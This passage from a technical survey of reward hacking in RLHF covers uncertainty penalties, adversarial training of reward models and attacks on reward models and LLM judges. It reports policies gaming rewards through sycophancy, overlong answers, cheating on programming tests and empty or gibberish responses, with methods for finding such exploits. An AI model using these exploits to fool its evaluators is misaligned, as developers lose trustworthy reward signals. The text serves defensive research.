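If a bad response has the same embedding as good ones, φ′·e is the same for all of them, whatever φ′ the adversary chooses, and so is the uncertainty. In the worked example, a response with a shift of (1, 0) and a true value of −3 would still have a worst-case value of 0.8. Raising B above 10 would make that value negative, but would also reject every good response with the same shift.

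Researchers who study uncertainty in neural networks call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) explains that an unconstrained network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones, so a distance-based estimate gives them high confidence. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) traces the problem to training that only requires a network to tell categories apart, which lets it discard much of its input. Reward models are trained in a similar way. If no recorded pair depends on whether a citation is real, the reward model may not retain that information, and responses with invented citations would look familiar.

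Extra final layers on the same network can't recover the lost information, because they all receive the same embedding. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) finds that such layers also tend to converge when trained together with the network, so even their ordinary disagreement can disappear. Changing the embedding is more promising. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that regularising a network's features can keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. For reward models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a compressed representation in which exploited responses stand out as outliers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes features from several layers of the reward model and penalises responses whose features a second network predicts badly. Using several layers may retain details that the last layer has lost. These methods make collapse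 less likely, but a policy can still learn to exploit whatever the new features leave out.

AdvPO's guarantee accounts for imperfect features only through a constant. For an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the score is at most u(x, y) plus a constant, with high probability. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect which responses look more uncertain. But the constant is only an upper bound on the error from the embedding. The actual error varies from response to response, which leaves room for second-order exploitation.

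The matrix M can also make the estimate too confident. People's choices depend on the difference between two responses, but M adds up the embeddings themselves. If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about the weight on politeness, yet M grows with each pair as if they did. In the worked example, the entry of 100 could come entirely from such pairs, in which case the shift of (1, 0) should be heavily penalised too. Zhang and colleagues miss this in their proof because they borrow a step from a theorem about rewards observed for one response at a time. Ono and colleagues avoid the problem with a matrix that sums over the embedding differences within pairs.

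Ono and colleagues also prove that looking only at the final layer overstates robustness, because letting the rest of the network change as well can only reduce the smallest change that flips an advantage's sign. In their tests, Δ still ranked responses fairly well. Its rank correlation with how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole network was 0.72. This supports using Δ to compare responses, but not as a guaranteed margin of safety.

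RPO and PET let the whole network change, so they could in principle separate two responses that began with the same embedding. Their theorems assume that some candidate reward model scores every response correctly. Even if one does, training still has to find it. When PET lowers the score of a bad response, it also tends to lower the scores of good responses with nearly the same embedding.

A worst case can also be defined without embeddings. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take the worst case over all rewards that have a given correlation ρ with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Their penalty depends on how much more often the new policy does something than the reference does, so a familiar embedding doesn't exempt a bad response. They tested the method in five simulated environments, not on language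 models. The penalty is very large for behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If ρ = 0.9 and the new policy always gives a response that the reference gives once in a thousand times, improvement is guaranteed only when the proxy scores that response at least 13.8 standard deviations above the reference's average, even if the response is good.

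## Searching for misleading responses and retraining the reward model on them

A worst-case method lowers scores that the preference data don't support, whether or not the responses are bad. Another approach is to find responses that the reward model overrates and add them to its training data. A bad response built to get a high score from the reward model is called an adversarial example. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second policy to write these responses. Their method, Adv-RM, also uses disagreement between reward models, but to guide the search instead of subtracting it from the reward.

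### How Adv-RM finds and uses its examples

Adv-RM needs a target reward model r₁, which engineers want to make more robust, and a second reward model r₂. It rescales each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt x, the threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses.

The obvious approach would be to reward the attacking policy for the gap between the two scores, as long as the target's score exceeds T(x). But both models may rate a good response highly and differ only on how highly. Bukharin and colleagues therefore gave the second model's score a much larger weight. The attacking policy's reward is

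r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

r₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

They tried λ = 8, 10 and 12. The constant C is large enough to make a response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. (Their appendix gives C as −25, presumably a slip of sign, since subtracting −25 would reward failure.)

Four invented responses show what this reward favours, with λ = 10, C = 25 and a threshold of 0:

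| Response | Target r₁ | Second model r₂ | Gap | Attack reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the models differ on how good | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Bad, and only the target overrates it | 0.8 | −1.5 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| Bad, and both models overrate it | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −20.5 |
| Ordinary, below the threshold | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −25.5 |

The plain gap would favour the first response, but the weighted reward favours the second. The third response is an error that both models share, like type C in the earlier example. Its attack reward is nearly as low as that of a failed attempt, so training steers the attacker away from such errors.

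Once the attacking policy has been trained, a filter keeps only the responses that score above T(x) and whose value of r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. If those values were normally distributed, about 2.5% of the starting policy's responses would exceed this cutoff.

Each surviving response becomes the rejected half of a new preference pair. The preferred half is a response from the starting policy that the target scores above average for that prompt. About 1,000 of these pairs are added to the original preference data, and a new reward model is trained from scratch on the combined set with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The attack is then repeated on the new model.

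Nobody checks the labels, so the examples take little work to produce. The method assumes that when the models disagree this strongly, the second one is right. If the second model wrongly gives a low score to an unusual but good response, retraining teaches the target model to make the same mistake.

### Disagreement as a penalty and as a search tool

Bukharin and colleagues also measured how closely disagreement between reward models tracks response quality. They used their 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on it that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. In a linear fit, disagreement would therefore account for about 0.25% of the variation in gold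 reward among ordinary responses and about half of it among adversarial ones.

They conclude that an uncertainty penalty mostly adds noise while the policy still writes ordinary responses. This is a fair conclusion about ranking, but the penalty depends on how disagreement relates to error in the score, which the correlation between disagreement and response quality doesn't test. Two models may disagree most where their errors are largest, and that correlation could still be close to zero if the errors went in both directions. In that case, though, subtracting the disagreement would lower underrated responses as much as overrated ones, which wouldn't help the policy choose between them.

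The correlation of −0.70 does not necessarily support a penalty for responses far from the data, because the attacking policy was trained to produce high disagreement. Training on a penalised reward pushes a policy towards low disagreement, and neither correlation covers the low-disagreement responses that make second-order exploitation possible.

(The target's scores were also similar in the two sets of responses. A large gap in the adversarial set therefore mostly means a low score from the second model, so the −0.70 partly reflects that model's ordinary ability to recognise bad text.)

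Disagreement between two reward models has to track error much more closely when it is used as a penalty than when it is used to search for misleading responses. A penalty fails wherever disagreement is low but the error is large. A search works as long as most of the high-disagreement responses it collects are bad, and missing an error leaves the reward model no worse than before. The same pair of reward models can therefore produce useful training examples even if its disagreement makes a poor penalty.

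### Attacks on leading reward models

In the experiment with the gold model, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 92.9% of 128 training prompts and on all the test prompts. The rate on training prompts fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold.

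They also trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Only 2.9% of its responses on training prompts met the strict test, and many of the others were good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So Adv-RM finds much worse responses than ordinary training produced in that time. Retraining the reward model on such responses won't necessarily help an ordinary policy, so the results of policy training matter more than the success of the attack.

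The team then attacked three reward models that were among the best of the time. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which attack had produced them. Two language models also judged 128 pairs, and a preference counted only if the language model gave the same answer with the order of the responses swapped. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the adversarial response higher but the judge preferred the other response.

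| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The three models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

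For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B identified fewer than a third of the attacks that people judged successful. Model judges can also overcount successes. When the attack on the Skywork model replaced words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 judged 56% of the attempts successful, compared with 20% for people. No fixed correction would account for both errors, so attack success rates based on a single model judge deserve caution.

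The human figures also give a rough idea of how reliable the automatic labels are. If the training pairs were of similar quality, people would not consider the rejected response worse in up to a fifth of them.

Attacks on one of the two Nemotron models didn't work on the other. This is partly by design for attacks on the larger model, because the smaller one served as r₂ and the attacker was rewarded for responses that r₂ scored low.

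### Policies trained on the new reward models

Bukharin and colleagues next trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the retrained reward models. The synthetic gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model, but its later decline was small. With real human preferences, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training, according to model judges.

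This is a delay in the sense used here. Ordinary training in the second setup peaked after about 80 steps, so even a threefold extension covers only a few hundred. RRM, which does no searching and only adds responses to other prompts as rejected examples, was a strong competitor, so some of Adv-RM's benefit may come from training on a wider range of bad text. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models on fixed pairs, barely differed, at 84.0 for Adv-RM and 83.3 for ordinary training.

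Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse. The proposed explanation is that the attacking policy's responses are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Two rounds of attack and retraining gave the best results, after which the attack no longer succeeded.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Each round uses as much compute as an ordinary run, since it trains one policy (192 GPU-hours) and one reward model (32 GPU-hours).

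### What it means when the attack stops working

If the attack fails after two rounds, there are three possible explanations. There may be few overrated responses left. There may still be plenty, but the attacking policy can't reach them from its starting point in the steps it has. Or the remaining errors may be ones that both reward models share, which the attack reward steers the policy away from.

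Retraining makes the last explanation more likely. Each new example teaches the target to agree with the second model, so the two should disagree less on responses like those the attacker found. That is an improvement where the second model was right, but the attack would also fail if the models had come to agree on a mistake. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a response if every reward model overrates it. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk that whenever policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they will settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

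Testing more prompts doesn't solve this. If an attack failed on all 128 prompts, one could be 95% confident that its success rate on similar prompts was below about 2.3%. But that limit applies only to the responses this attacker writes, and a policy trained on a different reward writes different ones. RAMBO and ARMOR have the same problem when their adversaries fail to find the worst case.

A small search can make adversarial training look more effective than it is. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a document-retrieval model before and after adversarial training. With a small search, the model seemed far more robust after training. Much of that apparent advantage disappeared when the search could score 16 times as many candidates.

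A different kind of search can also find errors in places that Adv-RM doesn't explore, since Adv-RM's attacker writes more or less natural text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacker whose output reaches the reward model as gibberish. Against a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, between 97.6% and 100% of the attacker's responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish never did, so the high scores came from the search and not from a general tendency to score strange text highly.

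This attack needs no second reward model, because anyone can see that gibberish is a bad answer. It can therefore find errors that a whole ensemble shares, but only among obviously bad responses. An ordinary policy with a KL penalty would probably never write such text. The reward models tested also had no adversarial training, and Zhang, Huo and colleagues leave that defence to future work. Their result shows how much one search can miss, but not whether Adv-RM's retraining would have helped.

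### Retrained reward models against new attacks

Reward models have many separate weaknesses, so there is no reason to expect fixing one to fix the rest. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open reward models on pairs of a good response and one that exploits a known weakness. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but one did so in only 21.4% of pairs when the bad response simply left out expressions of doubt.

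Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one attack protects against others. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on different kinds of altered text. They then edited each rejected response for up to 512 steps, stopping once it outscored the preferred response. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets (failures count as 512). In the last column, the attack inserts an irrelevant sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises.

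| Training | Misspelt and shuffled words | Swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| On misspelt and shuffled words | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| On gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
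| On several kinds combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Some robustness carries over to other attacks. For example, training on misspelt words nearly doubled the number of steps that gradient-guided swaps needed. But no version was trained on plausible word swaps, and that attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time against every version. The combined training only slowed it, raising the number of steps it needed from 49 to 83.

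The combined training also helped when a policy was optimised against the reward model. With 8-billion-parameter models, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy in 46.3% of comparisons and a policy trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies also stayed closer to their starting point. These gains are modest but statistically significant, although a persistent attacker could still fool the reward model most of the time.

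Tamber and colleagues didn't test Adv-RM itself, but Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained policies in three settings with known exploits: giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees (sycophancy), writing overlong summaries, and cheating on programming tests. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were as follows.

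| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Summary length in tokens | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on targeted exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Compared with the ordinary reward model, Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy, 72% of the rise in length and 39% of the rise in cheating, although it wasn't built to find these exploits. But a plain ensemble average, with no search, did almost as well. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. That fits the results, since these exploits look like normal answers and two similar reward models could easily give them similar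 scores.

The last two rows come from their own method. It trains one policy to exploit the reward model and, alongside it, a classifier called the auditor, which learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Retraining the reward model on that policy's responses worked better than Adv-RM, but it still left more than half of the cheating. Using the auditor to shrink suspicious rewards worked best. They call retraining a "one-time fix" that a policy can eventually get around. The auditor, however, is also frozen while the final policy trains, so the same objection applies to it. (Adv-RM is a rival method in this comparison, and the team may have tuned it less carefully than their own.)

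### Hardened judges against new attacks

The clearest before-and-after evidence concerns language models used as judges. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and its "yes" or "no" verdict becomes the reward. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a collapsed training run that led them to notice that judges could be fooled. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept accepting as correct. A single punctuation mark could fool some judges.

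Master-RM is a judge model hardened by adding 20,000 examples labelled incorrect to its original 160,000 training examples. Each added example was only the opening sentence of a model's solution. Master-RM almost never accepted any of ten test phrases kept out of its training data, and it agreed with people about as well as its best competitors did.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then used other language models to find new short, natural-looking strings that make a judge accept an empty answer. Against six general-purpose judges, at least one of these strings worked on more than 90% of questions in most tests. Against Master-RM, at least one worked on 2.3% to 9.6% of questions, depending on the dataset, whereas the old phrases had almost never worked.

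At first sight, most of the robustness carried over. But the collection also included a sibling of Master-RM, built from the same base model and the original 160,000 examples without the 20,000 adversarial ones. On the new strings, it did almost as well:

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversarial examples | 2.3% | 10.8% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Master-RM | 2.3% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 2.3% |

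The resistance to new strings therefore came almost entirely from ordinary training as a judge. Training on the adversarial examples made the judge resistant to similar phrases but added very little resistance to other kinds.

Li and colleagues hardened three judges with strings from their own search and found that variety mattered more than quantity. For one judge, Omni-Judge, strings from unrelated models worked on 30.4% of questions before hardening. Training on ten strings that covered nine different types reduced this to 4.0%. Training on the ten most effective strings raised it to 98.2%, and training on fifty strings drawn mostly from two types raised it to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a second judge showed no such sharp rise. Still, the results fit Bukharin and colleagues' explanation for why more than 1,000 similar examples did harm.

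They also repeated the search on the hardened judges, which is the test Adv-RM uses to decide when to stop. It had 0 successes out of 50 on Omni-Judge and 0 out of 807 on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge. They then searched on two other language models and collected 3,954 new strings. At least one of these worked on 10.3% of questions for the Qwen judge, and on 12.3% or 31.0% for Omni-Judge, depending on how they had hardened it. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a larger collection has more chances to succeed. But they show that a judge can pass a repeat of the attack and still have weaknesses that a search on other models will find.

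Those weaknesses didn't ruin training in the one setup where Li and colleagues checked. They trained a policy with half a billion parameters on mathematics problems for 500 steps, ten times with the original Qwen judge and ten times with the hardened one. The original judge accepted an average of 655 wrong answers out of 8,000, and five of its ten runs collapsed, which Li and colleagues defined as more than 200 wrong answers accepted. The hardened judge accepted 42 on average, and no run collapsed. On a second dataset, the number of collapsed runs fell from three to none.

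Most of the accepted wrong answers were empty responses, an exploit that the policy had found by itself. The hardening had targeted other strings, but it still cut the number of accepted empty responses across both datasets from 11,594 to 74. A 7-billion-parameter policy also exploited the original judge, though less often, but the team didn't train it against the hardened one, so it is unknown whether a more capable policy would find the strings that still work.

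## Relabelling the policy's own samples in repeated rounds

Adv-RM adds an attacker's responses to the training data as bad examples without anyone checking that they are bad. In relabelling, engineers instead collect new judgements of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Repeating this in rounds is iterated preference training. The new judgements provide information about errors that all members of an ensemble share, which Afrin and Shihab proved the ensemble's scores can't provide.

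### One round

With an uncertainty penalty in the reward, a round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes at least two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Annotators, or a stronger model, pick the better response in each pair.
3. Engineers retrain the reward model on the new pairs, usually together with the old ones. They also recompute the uncertainty estimate from the same data, by retraining the ensemble or updating the embedding matrix.
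4. They train a policy on the new penalised reward. The next round samples from that policy.

Relabelling can catch errors that the penalty misses. Most of the overrated responses that a penalised policy still produces are like C in the earlier example, and step 1 samples them even when nobody knows in advance where the errors are.

This doesn't work for good responses that the penalised reward underrates. The policy rarely writes them, so they get few labels and stay uncertain.

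Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced the procedure as "iterated online RLHF". Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of high-scoring responses in the training data. A policy trained to score highly could supply such responses. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also lists a 2020 project on summarisation among the early users of repeated rounds.

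People chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant provided 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, during which the assistant was updated roughly once a week. Each round trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing with the old ones. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so several versions were deployed at once to keep the data diverse.

They then ran a controlled test, training one policy on each of two datasets of the same size. One dataset held 44,000 comparisons of responses from the first assistant. The other mixed about 15,000 of those with 15,000 from a best-of-n policy and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain didn't come from having more data. It may not have come from the weekly rounds either, since two thirds of the mixture predated them.

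Relabelling also gets harder as the policy improves. The final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons between the first assistant's responses, 70% for the best-of-n policy and 67% for the weekly policies, presumably because good responses are harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers still rated the new policies lower than the reward model predicted.

### Current practice

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that training in production is rarely a single pass and that developers repeatedly update both preference data and reward models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends collecting preferences on the current family of models, but adds that the need for this is not well documented. It also says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

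Some developers still train without new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, optimises its policy against a fixed public reward model and adds a length penalty. It uses the prompts from the dataset that Bai and colleagues published, but not the preference labels.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account, and describes 15 generations of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta's researchers collected conversations with the new model, had annotators rank responses, and retrained 70-billion-parameter reward models on all the data so far. The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators on four batches of comparisons from 2024.

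| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model is fairly accurate on the batches it has trained on but only slightly better than chance on the next one. On conversations that annotators held with the model, accuracy on the next batch was between 50% and 55%. Changes in the policy are only one possible cause, since users' requests and the product changed too. Whatever the cause, a reward model that has just tested well on last month's data may be close to useless on data from this month, when the new policy trains against it.

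The rounds didn't stop overoptimisation. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%, while one trained on internal conversations preferred it in only 43.7%. In a test on real users, the number of people engaging barely changed and the amount each of them engaged fell by 2.9%. (Engagement is the company's target, which is not the same as being good for users.)

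Nie and colleagues responded by keeping the reward model's win rate below 65%, and the next three versions raised engagement again. This cap limits optimisation pressure in each round, so the recovery doesn't show that the reward model had become harder to exploit.

They also tested the effect of using newer prompts by running reinforcement learning twice from the same checkpoint. The prompts came from conversations with the latest model in one run and with earlier versions in the other. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

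### What new labels do to a confident mistake

Suppose each label is a direct but noisy measurement of a response's value, with a noise variance of 1. The average of n₀ labels then has an uncertainty of 1/√n₀, so reporting an uncertainty of u is equivalent to already having n₀ = 1/u² labels. That is 25 labels for C, where u = 0.2, and less than half a label for B, where u = 1.5.

After n new labels with an average of ȳ, the standard Bayesian update gives

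new score = (n₀r + nȳ)/(n₀ + n)

new uncertainty = 1/√(n₀ + n)

C has a score of 2.5 and a true value of −0.5, and B has a score of 3.0 and a true value of −1. If the new labels average exactly the true value and λ is still 1.5, the estimates change as follows.

| New labels | C: score | C: uncertainty | C: penalised | B: score | B: uncertainty | B: penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
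| 1 | 2.38 | 0.20 | 2.09 | 0.23 | 0.83 | −1.02 |
| 10 | 1.64 | 0.17 | 1.39 | −0.83 | 0.31 | −1.29 |
| 23 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.85 | −0.92 | 0.21 | −1.23 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.98 | 0.10 | −1.13 |

One label lowers B's score from 3.0 to about 0.2, but C needs 23 labels before its penalised score drops just below A's 0.85. Until then, the policy still scores highest by writing C. False confidence therefore makes the penalty too small and also slows the correction. Halving the error in a score takes 1/u² new labels, so an estimator that reports half the uncertainty needs four times as many.

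Real annotators compare responses instead of scoring each one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison provides at most a quarter of the information in a label with noise variance 1, so it takes at least 92 comparisons to provide as much information as 23 such labels.

If the noise is normally distributed, the formula is exact for a linear final layer on a fixed embedding, the kind of model behind AdvPO's uncertainty estimate. In such a model, the 25 earlier labels belong to other responses with similar embeddings. A neural network retrained from scratch may correct its errors faster, because the old network's confidence doesn't carry over. If no recorded comparison supported C's high score, a few new comparisons might be enough to correct it.

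Bai and colleagues found confident mistakes of this kind in a 52-billion-parameter reward model. For three pairs in a set of test comparisons, the model scored a polished but misleading response much higher than one that admitted ignorance.

New labels would fix such errors only if annotators noticed them. The crowdworkers in that project were not expected to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work. In the formula, ȳ is what the annotators report, not the true value. If they rate C at 1.5 on average, its score settles at 1.5 and C still beats A, however many labels they provide.

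### Choosing which samples to label

Labels are expensive, so engineers often use active learning, which means choosing the most informative responses to label. A common rule is to label the responses with the highest uncertainty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists this as one of two benefits of good uncertainty estimates. The other is that an agent can act cautiously where uncertainty is high. If both uses rely on the same estimate, a response that is scored wrongly but with low uncertainty will be neither penalised for uncertainty nor selected for labelling.

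In the example, one label reduces B's estimated variance by 1.56 and C's by 0.0015, so B looks about a thousand times as informative as C. A rule that always labels the more uncertain of the two would give B 25 labels before giving C its first. B would have 47 labels by the time C had its 23, even though the penalty had put B below A before any labelling. In a real pool, thousands of other responses would be labelled before C.

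Random sampling from the policy doesn't depend on the estimate. If C-type responses make up 5% of the policy's output, a round of 1,000 samples will include about 50 of them, and the more the policy exploits the error, the more of these responses get labelled. But random sampling works poorly for rare exploits. If C-type responses make up 0.1% of the output, each round will include about one, so collecting 23 labels could take 23 rounds.

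If this argument is right, choosing comparisons to label by uncertainty should do little better than choosing at random when uncertainty is a poor guide to error. Gleave and Irving tested this on human comparisons of summaries in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They fine-tuned an ensemble of 417-million-parameter reward models from one pretrained model, giving each member a new final layer and a different random half of the data. They then used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons to label, picking each from 16 random candidates. Neither the members' disagreement nor two other uncertainty-based rules did significantly better than random choice over five runs.

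Gleave and Irving then replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so that they could calculate each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and error was at most 0.36, so the ensemble was sometimes confident and wrong, which must be true for the argument to hold. However, the candidates came from a fixed dataset, not from a policy in training. They also found that human disagreement varied a lot between pairs. A rule that favours uncertain pairs can waste labels on pairs that people disagree about, which would produce the same result without any confident mistakes.

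Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which collects preferences on the current policy's responses throughout training. Their active method picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and made each round of selection and updating about 20 times slower.

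The rule helped one model, Gemma-2B, whose training sometimes collapsed. With random pairs, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, and varied widely between runs. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing by uncertainty, because the second step favours pairs about which the policy's implied reward is most confident. That step could even catch a C-type response if the policy produced it alongside an ordinary one.

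Outside language, the evidence is more mixed. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which ensemble-based selection helped in about three quarters of simulated-robot and Atari tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that its active method matched or beat the other methods on most control tasks when a program supplied perfect labels. When people supplied the labels, none of the methods tested did better with active selection than with random selection.

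Some recent methods still send labels where uncertainty is high. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) refers only the most uncertain pairs to a stronger judge and relies on the reward model for the rest, so a response like C would keep its score. Others combine uncertainty with further information:

- *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) calculates a lower and an upper estimate of each response's reward and uses them to choose which two responses to compare.
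- Sun et al. (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, relabel a few selected policy samples, refine an ensemble on them and retrain the policy. They report better policies than with competing methods.
- *Targeting Misalignment* (2026) asks for human feedback where the reward model and the policy conflict, and reports gains even with a biased reward model.

The last approach could select C if the policy assigns it a low probability but the reward model gives it a high score. That mismatch would presumably shrink once training had made C common, so the check would have to be run early.

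Choosing part of each batch at random is an easy precaution. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) finds that, in general classification tasks, adding randomness to a rule that selects examples by uncertainty loses little accuracy and can help when the first labelled examples are badly chosen. For a policy under training, the random part should come from its current output, so that common exploits get labelled regardless of their estimated uncertainty.

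### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) is the first systematic study of overoptimisation across rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model stood in for human annotators. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new reward model and then trained a policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.0001.

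They varied which preference data they trained the reward model on, how they combined reward models from different rounds, and where the policy started. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for each method, except for one combination of settings, which had four seeds. Every 300 steps, they measured the policy's gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whichever way the team combined the data:

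- Pooling all the data so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.
- Sampling from all rounds, while keeping the dataset at its original size, came second.
- Using only the latest round's data came slightly behind that.

Pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as many comparisons as the first, and larger datasets reduce overoptimisation even in a single round. But the other two methods also greatly improved on the first round with no extra data per reward model, so the source of the data matters as well as the amount. In the sampling method, allowing the same instruction to appear more than once made little difference.

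Most methods gained little after the third round. By then the proxy and gold rewards were much closer on the policy's responses, so there was less to correct. But some overoptimisation remained in every setup after four rounds.

The average reward also doesn't show the whole problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The discrepancy fell at first as the policy moved away from its starting point, but in every round it rose again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round. New labels therefore extended the range in which the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still move outside that range.

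(The measure can miss errors too. If a proxy ranked every response in exactly the wrong order and the scores were spread symmetrically, the two distributions would be the same and the discrepancy would be zero.)

### Ensembles built across rounds

Reward models from earlier rounds can serve as ensemble members without extra training. Their differences are also more useful than those between models trained with different seeds, because each was trained on responses from a different policy.

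Suppose that three old reward models give C a score of 2.5, and a fourth, trained on labels for C, gives it −0.5. The scores now differ, with a mean of 1.75 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a penalty with λ = 1.5 lowers C's score to −0.2. Taking the minimum lowers it to −0.5. The plain mean still puts C above A because the three old scores outweigh the corrected one.

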